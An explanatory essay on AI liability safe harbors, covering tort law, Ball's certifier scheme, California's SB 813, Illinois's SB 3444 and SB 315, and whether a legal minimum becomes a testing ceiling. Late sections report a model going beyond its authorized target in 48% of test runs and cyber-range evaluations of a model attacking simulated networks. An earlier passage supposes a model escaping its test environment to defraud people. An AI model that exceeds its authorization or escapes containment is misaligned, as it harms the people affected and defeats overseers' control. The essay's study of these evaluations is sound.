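# Safe harbors and the risk that AI safety testing stops at the legal minimum

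## How safety testing can earn legal protection

A safe harbor is a rule that reduces or removes legal liability for those who meet conditions set in advance. In proposals for artificial intelligence (AI), a developer meets the conditions through safety work, such as running specified tests, publishing specified reports or obtaining a certificate from an outside body. In return, the law shields the developer from some lawsuits that injured people could otherwise win. Legislators introduced bills of this kind in California in 2025 and Illinois in 2026.

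Safe harbors divide people who agree that AI developers should test their systems. Critics expect the legal minimum to become a compliance ceiling, the most that any developer does, because doing more brings no further benefit. They also expect developers to pick lenient certifiers, or to write documents instead of reducing risk. Defenders reply that ordinary liability already discourages testing, since a test that reveals a danger can become evidence in court, and that a well-designed safe harbor would lead to more testing. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the law works without a safe harbor.

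### Negligence and strict liability

A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages their property, and for which the victim can sue for money. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made much of it while deciding individual cases, so it differs from state to state. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the California bill, says that liability compensates people whom others have injured and that the prospect of paying gives everyone a reason to act carefully.

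Most tort claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, or in the words of California's Civil Code, by "want of ordinary care or skill". The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however much care the defendant took. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) recounts how American courts extended strict liability to manufactured products in the mid-twentieth century, at the urging of scholars who wanted companies to bear the costs that their goods imposed on others. Ball thinks some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to developers of advanced AI already, though courts and legislatures have yet to settle the details.

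Suppose a developer sells a town's water utility an AI agent to run its treatment plant. The agent misreads a sensor and puts far too much chlorine into the supply, and thirty residents fall seriously ill. If they sue the developer for negligence, their lawyers will want to know what tests it ran, what the tests found and what a careful developer would have done about the findings. Under strict liability, the residents could win without answering those questions if they proved that a defect in the agent had made them ill. Testing therefore helps a developer prevent accidents under either rule, but showing that it tested carefully helps its case after an accident only under negligence.

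### What compliance proves in court

The developer in the water case will want to argue that it followed standard industry practice or that it obeyed every regulation. American courts ordinarily consider both defenses but treat neither as conclusive.

The standard authority on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals decision. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, its captain could have heard the weather warnings and taken shelter. The owner could point out that few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible. He reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a cheap, available precaution, and that courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires.

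Section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is the usual reference for regulations. The Restatement is a summary of tort law published in the 1960s by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 288C, obeying a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence where a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions, because rule-makers write minimum standards for typical situations and a defendant may know that its own situation is not typical. If the developer's own logs had shown the agent misreading that sensor, passing every official test would be a weak defense.

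A regulation is ordinarily a compliance floor, a minimum above which other duties and incentives still apply. Compliance can still help a company in court, since a jury may well find it persuasive. When the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the California bill, they wrote in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a company can already argue that it fulfilled its duty by meeting a certifier's standards, and that courts can already accept the argument if the standards are good. The group represents plaintiffs and has an interest in keeping lawsuits available, but its account of the law is fair. There are exceptions to the ordinary rule. Ball notes that many states, in reforming their tort systems since the 1980s, have given defenses to companies whose products had federal approval or met federal standards.

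### What a safe harbor changes

A safe harbor gives compliance a fixed legal effect, when it would otherwise be one piece of evidence among many. A rebuttable presumption has a modest effect, since the court assumes the developer used due care only until someone produces contrary evidence. An affirmative defense is stronger because, if the defendant proves it, a claim that would otherwise have succeeded fails. A legislature can also declare that a developer "shall not be held liable".

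Whatever form the protection takes, its drafters must decide what the developer has to do, who checks that it did so, and which legal claims it no longer faces. They must also consider future victims, who lose those claims without having agreed to the exchange. The usual justification is that the safety work will leave fewer victims. But if the work is trivial, or the developer would have done it anyway, victims lose their claims without any real gain in safety.

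### Ball's competing certifiers

Ball's 2025 paper describes the exchange most fully. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the California bill, and at two research organizations, though the paper carries a note that its views are Ball's alone. The paper covers frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, which only a few companies build.

Ball's main complaint is about lawsuits over misuse, in which a customer does harm with a model and the victims sue the company that made it. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks AI will be just as foundational a technology, with even more uses. Negligence law depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that because intelligence lies behind everything people do, it is hard to name a misuse that the maker of a human-level AI could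 not have foreseen. Ball also does not want judges and juries with no special expertise to write the first real standards of AI safety, in whatever order accidents bring them cases. Litigation is also wasteful, since by the estimates Ball cites, victims receive only about half of the money that tort suits produce, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

The telephone comparison supports less than it may seem to. Ball concedes that providers of such technologies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America, so their example favors swapping liability for oversight and offers no support for dropping liability alone. A swap is what Ball proposes. It works as follows:

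1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies to write and enforce safety standards. An applicant must show technical and legal credibility and independence from the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these certifiers, or none. If it opts in, the certifier checks it against the certifier's own published standards and audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer is safe from all tort liability for harm that other people do by misusing its models. It loses this protection for conduct that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying.
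4. The commission periodically audits the certifiers. If one has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer that it certified then loses protection at once.

Ball wants the commission to license several certifiers so that they compete. Competition should hold down the cost of compliance and allow different methods of oversight, including ones that use AI, to be tried against each other. It should also leave room for specialists, such as a certifier for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The idea draws heavily on *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Developers could flock to the most lenient certifier, and Ball proposes the collective loss of protection in the fourth step to address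 that risk.

The protection does not block claims under a statute, such as a civil rights or consumer protection law, or claims for harm from a company's own use of its models. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. The residents in the water case would also keep their claim, because the agent failed without anyone misusing it.

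### California's SB 813 as introduced

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its March 26, 2025 version, turned the idea into a bill and widened the protection considerably. The state's Attorney General would designate one or more private certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) and later drafts called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant would have to submit a plan covering, among other things, how it would audit developers and address dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and which model updates would require a new certificate. The Attorney General could accept or refuse a plan but not modify it. A designation would last three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it sooner if, for example, a system the MRO had certified caused significant harm.

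To earn a certificate, a developer had to satisfy an MRO that it had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. The certificate gave the developer an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The only condition was that the certificate was valid at the time of the injury.

The defense lacked most of the limits in Ball's scheme. It covered every kind of AI system, not only frontier systems, and it covered accidents as well as misuse. It applied even when a developer had been reckless or grossly negligent, which would cost the developer its protection under Ball's scheme. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee read the defense as also protecting any company that deployed a certified system, and even the end user. On that reading, the residents in the water case would lose against both the developer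 and the utility, even if the utility's engineers had noticed the agent's errors the week before and carried on. Three advocacy groups pointed out that the defense depended on the certificate's status on the day of the injury, so a developer would keep it even while its MRO was in the middle of decertifying the system.

The bill had little support at its first hearing in April 2025. Fathom and 21 individuals supported it. Plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer advocates opposed it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet, whose members would have received the protection. The Chamber objected that the terms "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, a reasonable concern for a business deciding whether to pay for a certificate. In the first of several concessions, McNerney agreed to amendments that reduced the defense to a rebuttable presumption.

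### Illinois's SB 3444

The second bill did without certifiers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026 as SB 3444, applied to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it met these conditions:

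- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol on its website and had adhered to the protocol before releasing the model.
- It had published a transparency report when it released the model, summarizing the results of its assessments and what it had done about the risks.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person had done it.

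The protocol had to summarize, at a high level, the developer's testing procedures, the thresholds at which it would regard a model as dangerous, and its safeguards. The bill did not specify which tests to run or how well a model had to do on them, and it did not require an outside body to review the results. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer would use third parties, so a developer could comply by announcing that it would not. The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets, and could skip both if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially, in capabilities or risks, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal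 route brought in an outside evaluator, but developers did not have to choose it.

Because only intention or recklessness defeated the protection, it would have eliminated negligence and strict liability claims for critical harms. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that this is an unusual standard for a highly dangerous activity, where liability typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. The thresholds also had the strange effect of protecting developers only when the damage was enormous. In the original water case, the 30 poisoned residents fall below the threshold of 100, so the ordinary law would apply and the developer might have to pay. If the same mistake had seriously injured 150 people and amounted to a crime such as criminal negligence, a developer with its two documents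 in order would have owed them nothing.

OpenAI backed the bill in the spring of 2026. Its spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

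In May OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a report from the newsletter Transformer reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said the company had supported the bill as a step toward harmonized national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. That distinction is hard to find in the bill, which contains very little besides the safe harbor. It makes publishing a protocol and a report only a condition of protection, so a developer that did not want the protection would have no duty to publish anything. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

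### The law in December 2026

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its main duties begin a year later.

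From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York have similar frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

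A clean audit under SB 315 gives a developer no immunity. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and nobody can sue a developer merely for violating it. The same is true of the California and New York laws, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* confirms. But an injured person's ordinary negligence claim is separate, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* preserves existing rights and remedies, so the audit requirement sets only a minimum for compliance.

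Davis Wright Tremaine uses the term "safe-harbor provision" for a part of all three state laws that lets a developer satisfy the state's requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard the state has designated. In Illinois, that standard must include audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. The provision spares developers duplicate paperwork but is no defense to an injury claim. A federal safe harbor from liability does have advocates. In an article excerpted in *In The News*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, Ball calls a national standard that shields developers from most legal liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind.

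SB 813 also became law, without the part that had made it controversial. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Developers do not have to hire an IVO under SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes as voluntary and effective January 1. A state agency then has until the start of 2028 to decide how it will designate IVOs and on what grounds it will suspend them.

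The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops both the affirmative defense and the presumption that replaced it. It treats the fact that an audit took place as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer that passes an audit may tell the jury, but the jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more, much as Hand did in the case of the tugs.

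## The argument that a legal minimum becomes a ceiling

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued against SB 813's protection in April 2025. They compared the bill with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models to put safeguards in place. The staff wrote that it would have created a floor, though many people thought it too high. They described SB 813 as "setting a ceiling" because a developer had to do "just enough to achieve and maintain certification" and would then owe nothing for the damage that followed.

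### Four premises

The argument predicts how a profit-seeking company will behave, and it has four premises:

1. The prospect of liability motivates developers to take care now.
2. A safe harbor removes that motive once a developer has met the minimum.
3. The minimum falls short of reasonable care.
4. Nothing else gives developers a reason to close the gap.

The argument depends on all three premises. If liability has little effect on developers today, removing it would do little harm. If the legal minimum already amounts to reasonable care, it is acceptable for developers to stop there. And if customers or regulators would insist on more, developers will do more whether or not anyone can sue them.

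The committee's staff wrote that negligence law gives companies a financial reason to test thoroughly and to keep monitoring a product after release. A certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or exceed the certifier's requirements, and safety would become a "check-the-box" exercise. The requirements would miss some risks because no certification process can foresee every risk of a complex system that keeps changing, and certifiers might weaken the requirements further to win clients. Staff expected the incentives to be even worse for companies that deploy certified systems. Only intentional misconduct would defeat the defense, so a deployer would be safest in court if it never examined the system for dangers.

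In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) asked a panel on frontier AI policy to warn against safe harbors for similar reasons. Weil is the law professor who later called the Illinois bill's approach indefensible. He and Arnold think liability suits AI because nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. A rule written in advance has to name the precautions, while liability lets the company choose them, and the company often knows best how to reduce its own risks cheaply. The amount it could have to pay also rises with the harm, and courts decide after the event, when they know more.

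They expect that giving companies a safe harbor in exchange for publishing reports and accepting outside checks would "greatly reduce" the companies' incentives to do anything the law does not expressly require. They add that such a bargain would be historically unusual. Some states protect companies whose products have federal approval, as Ball points out, but federal approval is a much more demanding condition than publishing a protocol.

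The loss could also grow over time. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that safety practices could "ossify" while the field is still young if companies stop exceeding the requirements. Under negligence law, when a better practice spreads through the industry, companies that haven't adopted it face pressure to do so, because courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. A safe harbor with a fixed minimum removes that pressure until someone updates the minimum.

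### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause an accident costing other people $500 million. The developer can run no tests, run only the tests that a safe harbor requires, or do extra testing as well. Extra testing here includes fixing any problems it finds. The expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by its cost.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
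|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6% | $30m | $30m |
| Required tests | $2m | 3% | $15m | $17m |
| Required tests and extra testing | $7m | 1% | $5m | $12m |

The extra testing costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. Under strict liability that courts enforce every time, it is also worthwhile for the developer. The developer then pays for all the harm, so its total cost is the figure in the last column, which is $12 million with the extra testing and $17 million without it.

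Now suppose that running the required tests fully protects a developer from liability. The developer then pays only for testing, which costs $2 million for the minimum and $7 million for all the tests, so it runs only the minimum. Other people face a 3% chance of the accident instead of 1%, and they can no longer recover their losses.

The same safe harbor and tests that tripled the risk in the previous example reduce it if courts rarely make developers pay. Suppose only one harm in ten leads to payment, because victims cannot trace the cause or never sue. Without a safe harbor, the developer expects to pay $3 million if it does nothing, $3.5 million if it runs the required tests and $7.5 million if it does everything, so it does nothing. With the safe harbor, running the required tests costs $2 million and ends its liability, so it runs them and halves the risk.

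### Negligence has a ceiling of its own

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken reasonable care already owes nothing, so taking more care does not reduce its liability. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) prove that a profit-maximizing defendant meets the legal standard exactly in the simplest case, where everybody knows the standard and it is set at the level of care that is best for society.

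Suppose a jury would regard the extra testing in the example as reasonable care. A developer that expects courts to enforce negligence law every time will do all of it, for $7 million, and will owe nothing if the accident still happens. Then one of its engineers thinks of a new test that costs $1 million and would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm by lowering the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. A strictly liable developer would run the test, but one that faces only negligence claims has no legal reason to, unless it thinks a jury would expect a test that nobody else has thought of.

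Developers rarely know exactly what a jury will call reasonable, however, and that uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little, as Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their 1985 working paper sets out the mathematics. Let *x* be the amount of risk that a developer takes, *L(x)* the expected harm, and *F(x)* the probability that a court would hold the developer liable at that level of risk. The developer then expects to pay *F(x)L(x)* in damages. If it takes slightly more risk than *x\**, the level that is best for society, its net gain for each unit of added risk is

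[1 − *F(x\*)*] *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* *L(x\*)*

where *L′* is the rate at which harm rises with risk and *F′* the rate at which the chance of liability rises. The part before the minus sign is the added harm that the developer expects to get away with, and it favors carelessness. The part after the minus sign is the greater chance of having to pay for the whole accident, and it favors caution. Either part can be larger. Errors do not cancel out even when juries are as likely to be too lenient as too harsh, and Calfee and Craswell describe a plausible case of that kind in which defendants take too much care.

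Both mistakes can occur in the worked example. Suppose a developer sees an even chance that a jury would want more than the required tests. If it runs only those tests, it faces $2 million for the tests plus half of the $15 million expected harm, or $9.5 million in total, so it will pay $7 million for the full set instead. If it puts the chance at one in five, the total for the required tests falls to $5 million, and it stops at the minimum. A developer can also test too much. Suppose the engineer's new test costs $3 million but would prevent only $2.5 million of harm. A developer that sees an 80% chance of losing in court without the test, and no chance of losing with it, will spend the $3 million to avoid an expected $4 million in damages.

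A safe harbor removes this uncertainty, which benefits the developer and sometimes everyone else. It also removes the chance that a jury will demand more than the required tests, which was the developer's reason for going beyond them in the first of those cases. Under negligence, a jury sets the ceiling after an accident and can consider what this particular developer knew, including any warnings in its own logs. Under a safe harbor, a legislature, agency or certifier sets it beforehand for many developers, probably with more technical knowledge than a jury but without knowing what will go wrong. The change does harm if the new ceiling is lower, which depends largely on whether a set of tests fixed in advance can capture reasonable care.

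### Why the law usually combines regulation with liability

Under the ordinary American rule, a company that obeys the regulations can still be negligent. The standard economic explanation, from Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), is that regulation and liability have different weaknesses. A regulator does not know how much danger each company creates, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Companies know their own risks, but liability gives them too little reason to act on that knowledge, because victims may not sue or the company may not have enough money to pay.

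When the law uses both regulation and liability, each company takes the level of care that the regulator requires or the level that its exposure to lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The more dangerous companies go beyond the standard. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability, which spares the safest companies some needless expense.

The working-paper version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives an example with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard makes every company spend $86.12 on care. When liability is added, and each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, and every company that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm spends more than the standard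 requires. If each company has only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard is again $86.12 and no company exceeds it, so liability adds nothing.

A standard that works well as a legal minimum may be too low for a safe harbor, because its drafters could count on liability to make the more dangerous companies do more. A legislature should therefore raise such a standard before giving immunity to companies that meet it.

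Shavell's reasoning also suggests a third option for the worked example, in which the law makes the tests compulsory and keeps strict liability. The developer's choice depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for.

| Share of harm the developer pays for | Liability alone | Full safe harbor | Compulsory tests plus liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7% | No tests | No tests | Required tests |
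| 7% to 13% | No tests | Required tests | Required tests |
| 13% to 50% | Required tests | Required tests | Required tests |
| Over 50% | All tests | Required tests | All tests |

With these numbers, the safe harbor increases testing only in a narrow range. Between 13% and 50%, the developer would have run the required tests anyway, so victims give up their claims without getting any extra testing in return. Making the tests compulsory and keeping liability never leads to less testing than the safe harbor. Weak liability is therefore an argument for a safe harbor only where a legislature cannot or will not make the tests compulsory.

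De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) argue in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that a compulsory minimum can even lead a company to take reasonable care. Where liability works badly, they say, a company often saves money by falling far short of the negligence standard but not by falling slightly short, because a company already close to reasonable care can escape liability altogether by doing slightly more. Suppose the required tests are weaker and leave a 5% chance of the accident, the extra testing still brings it down to 1%, and 22% of harms lead to payment under a negligence rule that demands all the testing. Doing nothing costs the developer $6.6 million, the required tests $7.5 million and the full set $7 million, so it does nothing. If the law rules out doing nothing, the full set is the cheaper of the two remaining choices. A safe harbor built on the required tests would let the developer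 stop after spending $2 million.

Logue's *Coordinating Sanctions in Torts* (2010) argues that a regulatory standard should replace lawsuits entirely only if it is both an efficient floor and an efficient ceiling, and only if the agency fully enforces it. Illinois's SB 3444 would have met neither condition, since it let developers write their own protocols and had no outside body review the results.

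Fear of lawsuits can make a developer take more care, but it can also stop the developer from releasing a useful product. These calculations leave out the second effect, which is the basis of the best economic case on the other side. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model courts that sometimes hold a safe company liable by mistake. They find that full immunity for companies that a regulator has judged safe can be the best rule when society gains much more from an activity than the company does. When the gap is smaller, keeping liability but reducing the damages is better. They suggest that immunity might suit vaccines and other drugs but not airplanes.

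AI may well have large benefits that developers do not capture, as van der Merwe and colleagues accept. But in the model, a regulator examines each company's design before granting immunity and judges correctly more often than not. If the regulator sometimes approves an unsafe design, full immunity is best only when unsafe designs do more good than harm even without precautions. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but it is much harder to believe of an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

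### How much liability motivates developers today

AI developers face a real prospect of liability. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a wrongful death suit against Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). Megan Garcia brought the suit after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the chatbots, killed himself. Her claims include negligence and product liability. Such a ruling only lets a case continue, but that alone exposes a company to years of expense and the risk of a large settlement.

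The motive weakens when victims cannot show what caused their injuries. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Several companies may also have contributed to the system, including the original developer, another company that modified it and the business that deployed it. Weil and Arnold, however, expect that people will generally be able to link AI harms to particular systems. They contrast this with climate change, where nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular company's emissions.

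They probably have different harms in mind. Chatbot conversations leave a record, as does an agent that runs a town's water plant, so a lawyer can find out which system was responsible. People who commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks hide their methods. So the ceiling argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse, but Ball's plan would remove liability only for misuse.

The motive is also weaker when a harm exceeds a company's assets. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident does damage equal to its assets or ten times as much. In the worked example, a start-up with $50 million can lose at most a tenth of the $500 million, so it does no testing, just like a developer that pays for one harm in ten. A rich company would have to account for the whole $500 million, but perhaps not for the full harm of a pandemic that killed millions.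 Courts also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair.

The liability that SB 3444 would have removed gave developers a much stronger incentive to prevent some accidents than others. Many of the developers it covered could pay a judgment near the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage, so liability gave them a real incentive to prevent accidents of that size. It gave them much less incentive to prevent a catastrophe that cost trillions, because they could not have paid for most of the damage.

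Overconfidence can similarly weaken the incentive to test. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that under liability alone, the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. A developer that believes the risk is a tenth of its true size will see as little reason to test as one that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. Damages also feel remote when a case can take years or even decades to reach judgment.

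Liability gives developers an uneven incentive to take care, strongest for traceable accidents that a large company could afford to pay for. Instead of creating a safe harbor, legislators could strengthen that incentive by making lawsuits easier to win. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October 2026, would help third parties bring claims against developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Rhode Island bill, described by AI Frontiers, would make some developers liable for injuries to people who were not using their systems, if the AI acted in a way that would count as negligent or intentional in a human. The developer could have to pay even if it had been careful.

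### How much of the motive a safe harbor removes

SB 813's original defense came close to the full protection in the worked example, since it covered nearly every claim for injury or property damage. The rebuttable presumption that McNerney accepted in its place would have given much weaker protection, because a plaintiff could overcome it with contrary evidence. A certified developer that skipped an obvious further test would still have had to explain why to a jury. The amendment that the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed also limited the presumption to developers, so the deployer of a certified system would have had no protection.

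An exception for recklessness, like the one in SB 3444, has a more limited effect. A developer could lose the protection if it discovered a grave danger and released its model anyway, so it has good reason to act on what it knows. But the exception gives it no similar reason to look for unknown dangers through extra testing.

Ball's plan leaves developers liable for accidents, and some tests reveal the risks of both accidents and misuse. For example, a developer that tests whether its agent can break into computer networks learns what a criminal might do with the agent and what the agent might do by mistake. Any liability a developer still bears after qualifying for the safe harbor, called retained liability, therefore preserves part of its motive to test beyond the legal minimum.

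State borders also limit the loss, since developers sell the same model throughout the country. A California safe harbor would ordinarily do little to stop a Texan from suing over an injury in Texas, so a developer deciding how thoroughly to test a model would still have to consider most of the country's potential plaintiffs. A federal safe harbor would protect it from all of them. The ceiling argument is therefore much stronger against the national liability shield that Ball has recommended to the industry than against anything a single state could pass.

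### What else could reward extra testing

Customers might push developers to test beyond the legal minimum. The committee's staff suggested that certification might pay for itself by winning the trust of consumers, government buyers and businesses that deploy AI. If so, developers may not need legal protection as an incentive to get certified. But a certificate looks the same whether a developer barely passed or far exceeded the standard, so customers have no reason to pay more for extra testing unless they can see the results.

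Large customers can demand to know how a developer tested its system, and can write their demands into a contract. A water utility that uses an AI agent would have strong reason to ask, because if the agent poisoned the water supply, residents could sue the utility as well as the developer. The committee's staff read SB 813, as introduced, to bar residents from suing the utility if the agent was certified. A safe harbor that also covers deployers thus removes much of the customer's reason to ask. Weil and Arnold consider liability especially important for third parties like the residents, who have no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with.

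A company may also worry about its reputation. Logue treats social norms as a form of regulation because people who break them can lose valuable reputation and feel shame or guilt. A company can lose customers over a scandal even when a lawsuit against it would fail, and no court caps the loss. But the public has to know which company was responsible, so reputation is a weak incentive in many of the same cases as liability. It probably encourages care most at well-known companies whose products people use directly.

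Insurers could reward extra testing with lower premiums, but only if developers can be held liable. Suppose an insurer could measure the risk in the worked example exactly and charged no more than the expected cost of claims. A fully liable developer would pay $15 million for cover after the required tests and $5 million after the extra testing, so spending $5 million on that testing would save it $10 million in premiums. Under full protection, the premium would be zero either way. This is why Weil and Arnold told the California panel that insurance cannot replace liability, and that even compulsory insurance would stop tracking the risk if developers were safe from lawsuits.

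Insurers might do less than the example implies. Van der Merwe and colleagues found no clear public evidence in 2024 that frontier developers carried such insurance. They also note that insurers usually cap payouts, and that some researchers think people overstate insurers' influence on the companies they cover. Insurers also have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

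Direct regulation is the most promising substitute because it can apply whether or not a victim can sue, but the rules in force so far leave much of the gap open. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's 2025 AI safety law passed only after losing some of its safety and liability provisions. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a developer complied with a framework that the developer wrote. The maximum penalty there for a first violation is $1 million, a fifth of what the extra testing costs in the worked example.

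*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care, like negligence law, can require more than any fixed list of tests, and a blocked release could cost a developer more than many damages awards. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode ordinary negligence claims as well, most of the pressure on developers that now comes from juries would have to come from federal officials.

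## Whether a fixed set of tests can stand for reasonable care

Critics who worry that developers will do only what a safe harbor requires assume that no legislature or certifier can list everything a careful developer would do. A list of tests can fall short because it leaves out hazards or goes out of date, or because developers work on passing the tests instead of reducing the underlying risk. A regulator can add a missing test or replace an old one, but developers can also work on passing the new test without reducing the risk.

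### Missing hazards

A list of tests can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test it had built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it was authorized to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public version, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A safe harbor written before the incident would probably have omitted this test, and OpenAI could have qualified for protection for GPT-5.6 Sol without running it.

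A test can also fail to measure the hazard it was designed for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated computer networks and measures how far AI models get in attacking them. One of these networks, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the spring of 2026. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that came first, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking the equipment, which is what would matter most to a town's water utility.

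### How quickly tests go out of date

In the same round of testing, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI warned that networks without defenses would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it began building harder networks.

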